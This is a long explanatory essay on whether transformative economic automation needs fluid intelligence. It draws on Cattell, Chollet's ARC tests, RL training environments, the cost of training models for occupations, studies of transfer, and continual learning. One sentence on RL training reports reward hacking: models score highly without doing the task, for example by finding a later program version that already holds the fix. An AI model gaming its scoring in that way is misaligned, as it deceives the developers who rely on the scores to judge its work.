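# Whether transformative economic automation requires fluid intelligence

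## Fluid intelligence, crystallized skill and what transformative automation means

Transformative automation means machines doing most economically valuable work, changing growth and employment on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Researchers disagree about what kind of artificial intelligence could bring it about. Some think a system trained broadly enough on human work could do most of it with the skills it already has. Others think jobs contain too many unfamiliar problems for this, and that a machine would need what psychologists call fluid intelligence, the ability to solve such problems by reasoning and learning on the spot, with little help from prior knowledge. Its counterpart, crystallized intelligence or crystallized skill, is the use of previously acquired knowledge and practised ability on familiar kinds of problems.

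### Cattell's two abilities

Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, traced the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" to a 1943 article by the psychologist Raymond Cattell on testing adults. Cattell described fluid ability as "a purely general ability to discriminate and perceive relations", whether the material is new or old, and wrote that it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallized ability consisted of "discriminatory habits long established in a particular field". Fluid ability had originally produced these habits, but they no longer needed insight to work. Cattell later devoted *Theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence* (1963) to the distinction.

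An accountant who closes a company's books for the fortieth month in a row uses crystallized skill because the steps and the usual errors are familiar. If the company then buys a competitor and the two ledgers disagree in a way nobody in the office has seen, finding the cause takes fluid intelligence, though the accountant will also rely on their experience with ledgers.

Cattell owed much of the theory to another psychologist, Donald Hebb. Brown concludes from their letters that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Hebb had come to the subject by studying brain surgery patients. He and the surgeon Wilder Penfield tested a man of 27 before and after an operation that removed both frontal lobes, and the man's IQ score rose from 83 to 94. They took this as a fault in the tests. They suggested that the damage might show up in how such patients adapted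 to drastic change or organized their own affairs. Hebb later wrote that a person may need intellectual power to produce a better response for the first time, but not necessarily to go on producing it.

That remark matters for automation because, if people have already found the better response and recorded it, a machine might learn the habit without the ability that first produced it. Cattell's account gives this idea some support, since he thought that crystallized abilities determined the peaks of adult performance. But he was describing people, whose crystallized skills all began with fluid ability, and he had no reason to consider a learner that acquired them another way.

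### Chollet's definition for machines

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, defined a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for the system's priors (the knowledge it starts with), its experience (the practice it gets) and the generalization difficulty of the tasks (roughly, how far the test situations differ from the practised ones). If two systems have similar priors and get similar amounts of practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent system is the one that ends up more skilled. Chollet offered this as a useful definition for research and said he was not trying to find the one true meaning of the word.

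The formal version separates the learner from what it learns. During training, an "intelligent system" works on a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen procedure that turns situations into responses. The program is then evaluated on new situations without the system's help. Its skill is its average total score over all possible evaluations, and it counts as solving task *T* when that average reaches a threshold, θ<sub>T</sub>, chosen by the evaluator. Intelligence, by contrast, is a property of the system that generated the program, and depends on how little knowledge and practice the system used to do so.

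In these terms, an employer who automates a job acquires a skill program. Day to day, the employer needs the program's skill to meet the threshold θ<sub>T</sub>. The efficiency of the learning that produced the program affects its price and also matters when the job changes.

Chollet's central complaint was that developers can "buy" skill. They can write knowledge in by hand, as IBM's engineers did for the chess computer Deep Blue, or supply unlimited training data. His example of the second method is a table that pairs situations with suitable actions and responds to a new situation with the action for the nearest stored one. Such a table barely generalizes, and more data does not change that. It can still master any video game for which the developer can generate endless play, because eventually every situation that can arise will be close enough to a stored one.

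We can usually infer intelligence from skill in people, but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who learned chess can probably learn other things. Deep Blue's victories were not evidence that it could learn other things. Similarly, accountants may well use fluid intelligence in their work, but this does not show that accounting can't be done without it.

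Chollet did not think that developers could always get enough training data to produce the skill they wanted. OpenAI Five, a system for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. For driving, he cited a finding that 30 million training situations were too few for a network that learned only by imitating examples. He regarded the neural networks of 2019 as conceptually similar to a lookup table, able to reach any level of skill but only in situations that their training examples covered densely.

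Treating a machine's crystallized skill as pure recall underrates it, because the skill can extend somewhat beyond the cases in its training. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) review research on the internal computations of language models. Some of this research concerns "grokking", in which a network that seems only to have memorized its examples abruptly starts solving unseen ones, typically as its internal complexity falls. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models form compact, general procedures, which operate alongside memorized text and shallow rules of thumb.

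### The economic definition of general intelligence

Chollet accompanied his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids, and the test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry. People need no preparation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that every task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public. In 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a million-dollar prize for solving the puzzles. Their organization, ARC Prize, has since produced new versions of the test.

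ARC Prize objects to a popular definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a system that can automate the majority of economically valuable work". *ARC-AGI Series*, its introduction to the ARC-AGI tests, calls such automation "a useful goal" but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". ARC Prize reserves the term AGI for a system that can learn as efficiently as humans. Like Chollet in 2019, it argues that prior knowledge and training data can give a system skill and so mask how well it generalizes.

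This is an argument against inferring intelligence from automation, and it doesn't settle whether automation needs intelligence. If anything, it gives some support to the view that intelligence is unnecessary, since it assumes that developers can give systems skill at valuable tasks without it. But a task can require an ability even if performance on the task is a poor measure of that ability. A marathon time is a poor measure of lung capacity, because training and pacing matter so much, but nobody runs a fast marathon with bad lungs. Drawing a conclusion about automation from ARC Prize's position would require knowing whether developers could produce enough skill to cover most of the economy, at what cost, and whether the work would stay the same in the meantime. ARC Prize's closest claim is that a system can ultimately accelerate innovation only if it can acquire skills and reason generally.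 Innovation matters a great deal for growth, but it is a small part of what people are paid to do.

### What "requires" could mean

The claim that transformative automation requires fluid intelligence can be read in three ways. The strongest reading is that automation would not be transformative without it. Machines would take over many tasks, as earlier machines did, and growth and employment would continue much as before. A weaker reading is that full automation requires it. Trained skill could do most of the work and change the economy, but people would still do the rest. The weakest reading is that fluid intelligence only makes automation fast and cheap. On this view, trained skill could eventually cover every field, one at a time, but a machine that learned efficiently would save developers the expense of preparing it for each.

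If trained systems came to handle 80 of every 100 paid hours of work, and no further training let them do the other 20, full automation would require fluid intelligence. Whether a transformative effect would also require it depends on how much those 20 hours limit total output. If training could eventually cover all 100 hours but took forty years to do so, only the claim about speed and cost could still hold. Transformative automation means automating most work, not all of it, so proving that some jobs will always need fluid intelligence would not settle whether transformative automation requires it.

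At the end of 2025, ARC Prize itself took a view close to the one about speed and cost. In a review of its annual contest, ARC Prize (2025) said that a field of tasks is "reliably automatable" without new science if the underlying model has enough knowledge of the field and the tasks give a feedback signal that can verify success. However, collecting the knowledge and building the verifiers was expensive, specialized work, and ARC Prize judged that many automatable problems, if not most, would cost more to automate than society would then pay. It expected engineering progress to bring the costs down. Its claim does not cover work in which nobody can readily check success.

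### Novelty to the worker, the occupation and the training data

Arguments about unfamiliar problems also go wrong when people don't specify who or what the problems are new to. Chollet separated situations that are new to a system from those that are new to both the system and its developer, because a developer who foresees a situation can build in the answer. For work, the useful questions are whether a problem is new to the worker, new to the occupation or absent from the model's training data.

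A task can be new to a worker, a profession or a model without being new to the others. A young doctor who sees a first case of scurvy faces something new, but medicine has known the disease for centuries, and the textbooks used to train a model describe it many times. A tax rule that parliament passed last week is new to every tax adviser and to any model whose training ended last month. The filing habits of a small family firm are entirely new to a model because nobody ever wrote them down, though the firm's clerk has known them for twenty years.

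So a survey of how often workers meet problems that are new to them can overstate the novelty a widely trained model would face. It can also miss problems that are familiar to workers but hard for the model because they depend on undocumented local knowledge. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a June 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models see so much in training that a task outside a person's experience may be well inside theirs. He asked why models should be tested on tasks outside their training at all. Chollet replied that nobody can train a model in advance on everything it might meet, because the world changes every day. His reply works for a tax rule introduced last week but not for scurvy, which training can already cover. How much it matters for automation depends on which kind of case is more common at work.

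### The two positions

The case for trained skill starts from the claim that most work is ordinary. Patel repeatedly asked Chollet to name the point in a programmer's day at which it would become clear that a model was only retrieving and reapplying known solutions. He then described a world in which developers record every remote worker's screen, train a model on the skills in the recordings, and generate trillions of dollars of output while the workers go unemployed. He argued that people need drilling too, and spend their first 18 years getting it. Even original ideas may be combinations of existing ones. Patel said later in the conversation that he had been playing devil's advocate, but the argument doesn't depend on whether he believes it. If training covers nearly every situation in a job, the employer may never find out how the model would handle the rest.

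Chollet argued that jobs are not like that. He said that every hour of a person's life contains some novelty, and that software development consists largely of solving problems one has not solved before. He compared life to a map that is partly dark and keeps changing, so that a traveller cannot simply memorize every route. "You need intelligence the moment you have to deal with change, novelty, and uncertainty," he said. But he conceded that memorization could automate almost anything if the situations came from a "static distribution", meaning that their range and frequency stayed fixed, and when Patel asked whether most jobs were like that, he answered "potentially". He was therefore denying that trained skill could do everything. It is much less clear that he was denying it could transform the economy, although he did predict that there would be more software engineers in five years'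 time.

They disagree largely about how much paid work stays the same long enough to train a model on, and how fast developers can retrain the model when the work changes. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a model had reached human level on the leading test of adaptation to unfamiliar problems. AI without fluid intelligence is therefore a hypothesis to examine, and may no longer describe the best systems.

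## Automating jobs by training on them

Suppose a developer wants a model to take over bookkeeping but does not expect it to solve unfamiliar problems on its own. The developer then has to raise the model's training coverage, which is the share of situations in the job that resemble something in its training. AI companies do this in several stages, and the early stages are not specific to any job.

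### From pretraining to retraining

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a body of text. Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with roughly 200 million for a person growing up. This text teaches a model double-entry bookkeeping, the tax rules and the usual layout of an invoice. It contains far fewer records of someone closing a set of books, because people publish finished accounts and not the work behind them.

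Developers fill this gap with expert demonstrations. They pay bookkeepers to do typical tasks step by step and explain their reasoning, and then train the model to imitate them. Patel found data companies advertising very specific work, such as turning old documents into polished Word files or, for lawyers, writing securities filings. He estimated that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts.

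The model then practises in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Chris Barber and JS Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups for the research institute Epoch AI, describe environments that copy Excel, Airbnb and the Bloomberg financial terminal. An environment for bookkeeping could be a copy of an accounting program with an invented company's records. The model would close the month's books, and a program would compare its balances with the correct ones.

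In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) at Surge AI, which sells such environments, trained a model in this way on customer support. They simulated an online retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and products, and gave the model 1,000 training tasks. It attempted each task 16 times, each time in a fresh copy of the company. Experts wrote criteria for the final reply, such as identifying a power supply too weak for the graphics card, and a second language model scored each attempt by the fraction of criteria met. The training algorithm compared the 16 scores and adjusted the model to make the better attempts more likely.

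A model learns nothing from this method when every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the model solves at least once in 64 or 128 tries, so pretraining and demonstrations must already have made it able to solve them occasionally. Interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a later version of a program that already contains the fix.

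After deployment, the model encounters cases that were missing from the simulation, such as a customer who pays one invoice in three parts from two accounts. The developer collects the failures, builds tasks around them and retrains. Pandya, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Echoverse* that the benefit of an environment depends partly on whether it targets an interaction the agent fails. Their system at Microsoft Research can build full copies of workplace software, as well as small worlds that vary one diagnosed failure. Retraining improves every copy of the model at once, but someone has to experience the failures first. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra describes her co-author Arvind Narayanan's argument that this limits the speed of progress, because developers must wait for the data and users may not want to be test subjects.

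### The fixed cost of a skill

All this training is a very inefficient way to learn bookkeeping, but a developer pays for it once and can then run as many copies of the model as there is work for. An employer has to pay to train each new person. Patel argues that developers can be "ludicrously inefficient" in training and still profit, because they spread the cost over billions of uses.

Suppose it costs $50 million to train a model for an occupation of 100,000 people who each earn $60,000 a year. The training costs $500 per worker, or about three days' pay. For an occupation of 200 people on the same salary, the same training would cost $250,000 per worker, or more than four years' pay.

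Jobs also change, and models cost money to run. Suppose running the model costs a fifth of the wages it replaces and retraining it costs $10 million a year. Over five years, training and retraining cost $100 million, and replacing each worker saves $240,000. Automating the large occupation saves $24 billion. Automating the small one saves $48 million, less than half the cost of training and retraining. Under these assumptions, an occupation needs about 420 workers for automation to break even, and more if the work changes faster.

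The $50 million is an invented figure, but it would buy a lot at recent prices. Barber and Denain heard of prices from $200 to $2,000 per task, and about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product like Slack. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected the computing for each task to cost about $2,400. They assumed that developers would use each task in five training runs, each with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per run. At the upper prices, $50 million would pay for ten software copies and about 10,700 tasks, including the computing. That is more than ten times as many tasks as Mehta and colleagues used.

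Work within a large occupation can be specific to small groups of workers. If 100,000 bookkeepers work for 20,000 firms and each firm has its own habits, automating the part of the job that depends on those habits is no more economical than automating the 200-person occupation. It is profitable if training for other jobs already covers most of that part, or if the model can learn the rest from a few examples. Learning from few examples is close to what Chollet means by intelligence, so an argument that relies on trained skill alone works only if training transfers between jobs.

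### The case its supporters make

In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) founded Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces with the aim of automating the whole economy. They measured the market by the wages paid each year, $18 trillion in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide. They expected most of AI's value to come from ordinary labour rather than machine geniuses.

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (2025) accepted that models trained by reinforcement learning on narrow tasks cope badly with other tasks. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do many tasks without separate training for each because it had been trained on so much varied text, and the paper predicted that training on thousands of varied environments would do the same for reinforcement learning. It estimated that this would require tasks amounting to about 10,000 years of human work. The Chinese model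 DeepSeek-R1 had trained on the equivalent of about six years, some 600,000 mathematics problems at five minutes each. To get enough tasks, the paper proposed having models rebuild existing software, because a program can check the copy against the original.

Mechanize's founders predicted that such training would produce models "capable of quickly adapting to entirely new tasks", although they are often taken to argue for skill without adaptability. This ability is close to fluid intelligence, acquired through practice. They also doubted that rebuilding software would be enough to automate all labour, since a model might become an excellent programmer and still be poor at management or at planning outside software.

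Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, made a claim that depends less on generalization. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Douglas said that existing algorithms could automate white-collar work if developers had enough data of the right kind, even if algorithms never improved again. Bricken added that this would hold even if people had to spoon-feed every task to the model. Compared with the salaries at stake, Douglas thought, the expense was trivial. Both expected to see white-collar work automated within five years. (Douglas and Patel are investors in Mechanize.)

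The arithmetic supports the case for automating jobs by training on them when the occupation is large and its tasks are standard, but less so when the work is specific to a few people. Douglas also made the claim conditional on feedback. He attributed the rapid progress in programming to tests that immediately show whether code works, and said that nothing comparable exists for a great essay.

### How far practice transfers

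Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured how training in one environment affects performance in others. They used two small language models and five environments, including a web shop, a search task and a simulated household. The models became much better at the environment they trained in. For example, the smaller model's success rate in the household rose from 13% to 92%. In environments it had not trained in, its average gain was 3.3 points, and the larger model's was 3.4.

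The averages include cases where training in one environment helped the model in another and cases where it hurt. Training the larger model on search raised its web-shop score by 18 points, because it had learned to pick out key details for its queries instead of pasting in the whole instruction. Training it on a grid world called BabyAI cut the same score from 29 to 10. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. Training on several environments in turn, or on a mixture, gave consistently better results.

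Other studies also suggest that variety helps. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that as the number of training environments rose from zero to nearly 2,000, the average score on four outside tests rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The tests covered web search, databases, airline customer service and multi-step use of software tools. Much of the gain came from web search, and returns diminished after about 500 environments. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) found that adding new kinds of problems, up to 400 environments, kept improving a model's general reasoning. Continuing the model's original training instead gained only half a point, despite using more than three times as much computing.

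Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple (2026) expressed this as a quantitative law in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. They generated 458,752 tasks in 64 simulated apps, trained 849 models on different mixtures, and tested them on unfamiliar tools and tasks. As the training budget grew, new tools and databases became more valuable than further tasks with the old tools. A formula that accounted for this variety predicted the results of the largest training runs with an average error of 0.03 on a normalized score, compared with 0.17 for a formula that only counted tasks. The models learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, so the law may not hold exactly for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Still, it suggests that developers can plan for transfer and achieve it by spending on more varied training.

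Transfer also depends on how closely the new tasks resemble the training tasks. Mehta and colleagues' model improved from 25.4% to 36.8% on new tasks at the same simulated retailer, and gained between 4.5 and 7.4 points on three outside tests of customer service and tool use. A far larger share of the gain transferred than in Xi and colleagues' study, but the model was much larger and the outside tests resembled the training. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) deliberately varied how far the test problems were from the training problems. Scores rose by an average of 0.56 on problems from the training families and 0.63 on new families of optimization problems. The gains were smaller when the structure of the decision changed (0.24) or the agent had less freedom to probe (0.16).

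A separate difficulty is that some work is hard to score. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared models that practised on checkable problems with models rewarded by a learned estimate of human preferences. Practice on checkable problems improved reasoning, but open-ended conversation stopped improving early. Preference training on open-ended requests improved conversation and also produced large gains in reasoning and coding. Developers may therefore be able to train models on work that is hard to score, though the reward would only approximate what people want.

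These studies measure training coverage at the level of software tools, and nearly all their tests involve computer tasks. Controlling robots is further removed from those tasks, and in late 2026 general language models overtook the systems built specifically for it. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 second in its index of robot benchmarks, ahead of every dedicated controller. Language models operate robots by writing code, and across 21 models, those that were better at coding tended to be better at controlling robots (a rank correlation of 0.81). Much of their ability to control robots therefore seems to have come from training for other tasks.

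The two leaders, however, beat the results predicted by their coding scores by 382 and 190 points, on a scale where 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a rival by ten. Playground believes that the laboratories trained these models specifically on robots, but says that public results cannot establish the cause. A better ability to adapt could produce the same pattern. The best language model completed one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in one benchmark, at about 30 minutes and $115 per success. Playground calculates that another year of progress at the pace since September would raise this to nine in ten, at about $12 per success.

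### Quantity, quality and coverage

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, distinguishes three kinds of shortage in the data this training needs. A shortage of quantity means the developer has too little of a kind of data it already has, such as bookkeeping tasks at the same level. A shortage of quality means the data show the right skill done badly, or the exercises are too easy. A shortage of coverage means a skill is missing from the data altogether. For example, a developer might have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

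The distinction between quantity and coverage helps explain the experiments on transfer. Extra tasks with familiar tools add quantity, while new tools and databases add coverage, which Szot and colleagues found increasingly valuable. A small occupation with undocumented habits also lacks coverage, and more computing cannot supply it.

Forethought agrees with the critics of trained skill that current algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the full economy, but it does not expect anyone to collect that data. In its account, AI companies would train models to do one occupation, AI research, and those models would improve AI software faster and faster inside a data centre. This would produce, among other things, a sample-efficient learner, a system that needs as little experience as a person to acquire a skill. It would then learn the other jobs.

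The plan assumes that a learner developed on digital tasks would also work on other tasks, even though trained models transfer poorly. In reply, Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-learning algorithm, mastered each game when trained on it. Engineers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people can use it to learn string theory.

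Such a learner would still need data about each job, but not much. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would produce more than 300 years of experience. Firms might refuse to hand over records that give them an edge over competitors. Forethought suggests that AI companies could pay for the records, or train a model that only the firm supplying the data may use. The skills an exclusive model learns can't be copied to other firms, so such a model would be uneconomic for many firms under today's methods. It becomes attractive only because the efficient learner makes training cheap.

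### Fluid ability as a product of trained skill

If Forethought is right, AI can begin automating the economy without fluid intelligence, because a system trained to do AI research could invent a machine that has it. People would not have to build that machine themselves before automation could take off. But a machine that learns efficiently would still do most jobs. The argument does not settle whether trained skill alone would be enough for those jobs, and Forethought is more pessimistic about that than Douglas and Bricken.

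Patel found the plan hard to believe. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he doubted that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would find an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. He also thought the laboratories' efforts to train skills in advance showed that they did not expect to find one soon either. By June 2026 he was treating the question as open.

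A system can invent an ability that it lacks. Evolution produced human learning without any intelligence, though it took an immense time and countless failures. Researchers, human or artificial, can measure how many examples a new learning algorithm needs and keep the algorithms that need fewer. This work can be scored automatically, and reinforcement learning is best suited to work of that kind. Choosing which ideas deserve an expensive experiment is harder to score. Forethought says that data showing good research taste are scarce and that generalization from reinforcement learning still seems fairly limited. If that continues, developers may have to build training data for most parts of AI research, which could significantly delay its automation.

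Forethought also raises its own objection, which it calls the "paradigm tax". A model that matches human researchers does so partly because it was trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs about current methods. When it invents a method as important as the Transformer, no such material exists yet. A few papers about the method would not be enough for a model that learns inefficiently, so the model could be worse than human researchers at using the technique it had just invented. Developers could have AI write a large and varied set of examples for each new method, but this takes time and computing, and models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data.

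Forethought expects the lack of training data on new paradigms to slow AI progress without stopping its acceleration, because every new paradigm starts with no human writing about it and so the handicap is about the same each time. It would be surprised if data problems of all kinds more than doubled the length of the intelligence explosion. However, the equal handicap is an assumption. The first new methods will probably resemble current ones, so existing human writing will still help with them, but later methods may have less in common with anything people have written about. The slowdown would then grow until the AI researchers had the sample efficiency they were trying to invent, and could master a new idea from a handful of papers.

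## Learning on the job after training ends

People at work routinely learn from very little data. A new employee learns how an employer wants things done through a few months of mistakes and corrections, most of which nobody records. Patel has argued that this learning accounts for much of a worker's value and that no amount of training in advance can replace it. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for the machine equivalent, which is lasting improvement from experience after deployment.

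### The transcript editor

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show. He wanted them to make automatic transcripts readable, pick out clips to post and write essays with him. These short tasks begin and end with text, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite a transcript, but he still paid a person to do it because he had no way to teach the model his preferences over time.

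The model did learn within a session. After Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed it the new version, its next suggestions were good, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He could leave written instructions for the next session, but he compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving the next pupil notes on what went wrong.

Bricken had said that white-collar work could be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel disagreed. He estimated that if progress stopped, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear, even with more data on the tasks, because models would do many subtasks tolerably but could not work as employees. His figure is a guess, informed mainly by attempts to automate one small business. Losing a quarter of office jobs would be an enormous change, but well short of automating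 most work. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

### What the laboratories' spending implies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel also argued that the money laboratories were spending to teach models skills such as Excel and web browsing in advance is wasted if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't, he argued, human-like AI is not close, because people don't rehearse every program they might one day use.

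Patel thought that much of a job is specific to the company, which limits the savings from training a skill once instead of having every copy of a model learn it separately. He accepted the case for training once when the skill was using a common tool. At a dinner, he gave the example of a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there called this a textbook problem for which one could easily train a model. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and Patel thought it would not be worth the trouble to build a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and another for its next small task. The 200-person occupation presents the same problem, but here it occurs within a single job.

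The spending is weaker evidence about when better learning will arrive. A company that expected a human-like learner in three years could still make money from Excel skills until then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the spending differently in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview with Patel. He said that Anthropic builds environments to make models generalize and does not try to cover every skill. Like Mechanize's founders, Amodei expected variety to improve generalization in reinforcement learning, as it had in training on text. If he is right, heavy spending on environments is little evidence of whether a laboratory expects its models to learn at work.

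### Whether AI must learn as people do

Replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of it, including the doubt that white-collar work would be automated on a massive scale without further progress. But he thought reinforcement learning could closely resemble how people learn at work, which is mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. A model could train on both kinds of feedback. It would learn less well than a person because it judges its own work less reliably, especially once training rewards it for judging that work to be good, and because it learns less from each piece of feedback. Greenblatt considered these to be differences of degree and thought both were shrinking.

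He guessed that simple fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a bit of reinforcement learning would solve Patel's transcript problem, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy-to-use product. He thought that on most useful tasks, something other than missing experience was holding models back. In software engineering they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they were poor agents or became confused. This second argument will weaken as models stop failing for other reasons, because missing experience will then matter more.

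Greenblatt expected developers to make up for poor sample efficiency with more data and computation, and to automate AI research before any model learned as efficiently as the best humans. He estimated that a human lifetime involves about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations of computation, and he expected training runs to use 10<sup>27</sup> soon. A model that needed no more data or computation than a human to learn the same things would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once.

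Amodei doubted that continual learning was necessary. In the interview with Patel, he said that training already gives models much broader knowledge than any person has. They can then use in-context learning, which means using information in the current input without further training. He said this was like learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He thought training and in-context learning together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would certainly be enough to generate trillions of dollars of revenue. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

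Amodei's best evidence came from programming. An engineer may take six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read it into its context. Anthropic's customers seldom complained that its coding agent lacked a year's experience at the company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is already a written record of the work. Amodei suggested that a model doing a video editor's job could study past edits, read what the audience writes online and question the staff.

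Amodei sells these models, and his claim about revenue is weaker than it sounds. Workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, so an AI company could earn trillions without automating most of their work. His argument about context is stronger. If a clerk reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens (the amount of input a model can use at once) holds 33 days of work, and six months would need about four million. Patel, however, counts roughly a million tokens for an hour of video, so a video editor would fill the same window with about an hour of footage.

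### Notes, retrieval, summaries and retraining

When the full record doesn't fit, the harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls) has to select what to keep. A bookkeeping agent might learn, for example, that one supplier's credit notes belong in the month of delivery because an auditor once objected to the usual treatment.

The agent could write the rule in a file and read it at the start of every session. This works well for rules that fit in a sentence, but badly for a sense of which irregularities the owner cares about, which the agent may have learned from dozens of small reactions and cannot put into words.

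With retrieval, the harness stores old records and fetches the few that look relevant to the current task. The agent can consult far more history than it could read at once, but only if the search finds the right record. A credit note from a different supplier might raise the same issue as a stored case without resembling it. Lessons also stay scattered across many records unless something combines them.

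Context compaction replaces a long session with a summary so that work can continue. The summary might include the rule about delivery months but not the auditor, so the agent would have no reason to keep the rule when it looked like a mistake. Patel reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an optimization they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

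Periodic retraining changes the weights themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, pointed out in reply to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the forecast has companies doing this weekly and eventually daily, with more and more data from real work. He gave even odds of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028. For the credit notes, though, the agent would keep making the mistake until the next version arrives, and a single firm's habit may be too rare in the data to affect the weights. *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, in the newsletter Interconnects, similarly argues that frequent releases can feel like continual learning even though the model is not updating itself after noticing its own failures.

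Patel explained the difficulty with rare habits in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay. Models learn efficiently within a session because they store a great deal about each token. Meta's Llama 3 70B keeps 320 kilobytes per token of context, about 35 million times as much as the 0.075 bits its weights hold per token of training text. Learning by updating weights therefore takes far more examples. Cursor Tab, a code-completion model, does learn continuously from its users, but it learns only which edits people accept, and it does so from over 400 million requests a day.

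Patel thought the most promising remedy was on-policy self-distillation. In this method, a model attempts tasks without the record of an earlier session, and training pushes its predictions towards those it would have made with the record. This stores the session's lessons in the weights without anyone having to write an automatic test of success. He also described a more speculative method, "dreaming", in which a model builds simulations of its workplace and practises in them.

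Updating a model's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls this problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode about the company he founded with Javed. Contrary to Amodei, they argue that a model must keep updating its approximations because the world is so much more complex than any model or simulator.

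### How much agents improve with experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents gain from repeated work in one setting. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries to answer later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes formats, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

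They ran each system with and without its accumulated experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without).

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. This measure separates learning from prior ability, because a strong model that learns nothing has a gain of zero. The table gives average gains for two models with different kinds of memory.

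| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent with automatic compaction | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notes kept by the model | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Retrieval of stored memories | not tested | 20.2% |
| Playbook updated after each problem | not tested | 8.6% |

Keeping everything worked best for Sonnet, and only retrieval did as well for GPT-5.4. Notes lost much of the benefit. The margins of error reach nine points, so the smaller differences mean little. Agents also kept early, mistaken beliefs after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues used models from the first half of 2026 and sequences of only tens of problems, and they tested no method that updates weights. In their tests, the usual substitutes captured at most a quarter of the available improvement, which supports Patel's description of the models he was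 using.

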